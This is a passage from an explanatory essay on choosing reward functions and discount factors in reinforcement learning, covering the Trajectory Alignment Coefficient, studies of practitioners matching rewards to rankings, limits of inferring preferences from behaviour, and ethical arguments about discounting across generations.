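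The effect of a reward depends on the discount factor, so it makes sense to specify the two together. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) does this by treating two reward-discount pairs as equivalent if they produce the same optimal policies.

### Testing a reward against a person's ranking

Once someone has written down a reward function and a discount factor, they can check whether the pair ranks behaviours as the person does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It takes pairs of behaviours that a person has ranked and compares her ranking with the one implied by their expected discounted rewards. If there are no ties, the score is

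$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way}-\text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

which ranges from −1 to 1.

In their example, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 4, which is more than staying parked earns, but most people would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and the gamble form six pairs, and the reward function ranks the other five the same way people do, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

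The score can also test a discount factor. Suppose a grower prefers Early at payments of 1.1 and 1.2 and Late at 1.3 and 1.4. The score is 0 for γ = 0.9, which ranks Late higher in all four cases, and 0.5 for γ = 0.5. Every γ between about 0.54 and 0.67 scores 1, so her four choices do not determine a single value. The result also depends on which behaviours she compares. Muslimani and Johnstonbaugh's team prove that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two behaviours only if they have the same distribution of starting states, because otherwise the term −φ(s<sub>0</sub>) does not cancel.

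The team tested the score on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim is to spend as much time as possible without hunger. Participants studied a ranking of 12 recorded behaviours, which the researchers described as an expert's. They then chose repeatedly between two reward functions, trying to match the expert's preferences. Each participant worked under three conditions:

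| Information available | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Reported workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the alignment score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also the score and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

When given only the reward functions, 55% of participants did no better than chance. People who work with rewards professionally therefore struggle to tell which preferences a reward function expresses, and the score helps them greatly.

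However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's measure of success, the time without hunger. The study shows that people can match a reward to a known standard, which is easier than finding out what somebody values. Every agent used a discount factor of 0.99, so the experiment varied only the reward, although the score applies to a reward and a discount factor together.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used preferences from a real person, although that person was one of the researchers. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had seen the score, and in 20% when they had not. Both figures are uncertain because each group had only five or six people. The work was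 also slow, since even practitioners who saw the score adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

The score is useful only with enough comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that, in a racing game, the score predicted preferences between trained agents comfortably better than chance only once the dataset held about 100 preferences.

### Who can supply the input

A person deciding about her own income can supply most of the input herself, by answering questions or by letting someone study her choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example of the second method. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, safety and scenery, and this improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

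We can infer less from a person's choices alone than from her answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if an observer assumes the wrong discount factors, the rewards that fit the observed behaviour may not include the true ones. Skalse and Abate prove that when a person's discount rate is not constant, her behaviour generally does not reveal enough about her rewards to identify the policy that is best for her.

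For a machine, a designer's instructions can replace preferences. Bowling and colleagues let the designer observe things the machine cannot and send it rewards that are already discounted, so the machine only has to add them up. The machine needs no discount factor of its own because the designer has chosen one. Instructions in words, however, usually leave gaps. A designer who tells a self-driving taxi to balance safety, punctuality and energy use has named three goals without saying how much of one is worth giving up for another.

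Axioms of rationality can determine the form of the input, as temporal γ-indifference does, but not the value of γ. They can also reveal inconsistent answers, such as a price of 0.8 from someone who says she discounts at a constant rate and takes the rewards at face value, but they do not determine which answer she should change.

Ethical argument can go further when the rewards belong to different people. If each year's crop feeds a different generation, and generations deserve equal treatment, it is wrong to discount later crops merely because they are later. This rules out every γ below 1, except to allow for the chance that later generations will not exist. Equal treatment does not settle whether to maximise the sum or protect the worst-off generation. It also leaves open whether a one-off loss matters, since average reward, which ignores such a loss, and average overtaking, which counts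 it, both treat generations equally.

These sources can give one person conflicting answers. Suppose a grower's own price for a year's delay is 1.25, but she also manages orchards in trust for future generations and thinks she should weigh their interests equally. With compensation for delay, her price as a trustee is 1. If the owner of Late offers 1.2, she should take Early for herself and Late for the trust. The trees and the payment are the same in both cases, so she has to know which role she is choosing in.

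### When the answers may be mistaken

One objection to relying on people's answers is that the answers may be wrong. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that changing people's beliefs about a program's abilities changed which behaviours they preferred. The paper also cites research showing that framing and irrelevant comparisons influence preferences, and that people sometimes form a preference only when asked for it. If a grower makes up her price of 1.25 on the spot, it seems a weak basis for a discount factor.

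Some of these mistakes are about facts, and better information can correct them. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who assumes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car will make errors, that preference can lead to a disaster, even though her aims may be sound. The remedy is to tell her how well the car will drive and ask again. But Dandekar and colleagues assume a true reward function and judge preferences by how well the resulting policy performs on it, so their theory cannot show that the reward function itself is mistaken.

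Bowling and colleagues reply to a related worry, that psychologists have found human behaviour to be irrational. They point out that a person's goals are different from how the person acts in pursuit of them. Someone who often skips the gym may still clearly and consistently want to be fit. This is a fair reply to evidence about behaviour, but it is weaker against evidence that people's stated goals change with the wording of a question. Asking the question in several ways helps with that problem. If the grower says 1.25 today and 0.8 tomorrow, she can look at what each answer implies and decide which she accepts.

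A person may also keep her answer after she has seen the facts and the consequences of that answer. Ben may want to sell the cask in year 10 even if he knows exactly what it would fetch in year 20. He could still be wrong, perhaps because he gives too little weight to his later life. But that criticism is an ethical argument about how much his later years should count, so it replaces his input with a different one.

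Small errors in the stated price often do not change the decision. If the grower's true price lies within 0.1 of her stated 1.25, she should take Early at a payment of 1.1 and Late at a payment of 1.4. At 1.2 the right choice is uncertain, so she has reason to think harder about how much she minds waiting.
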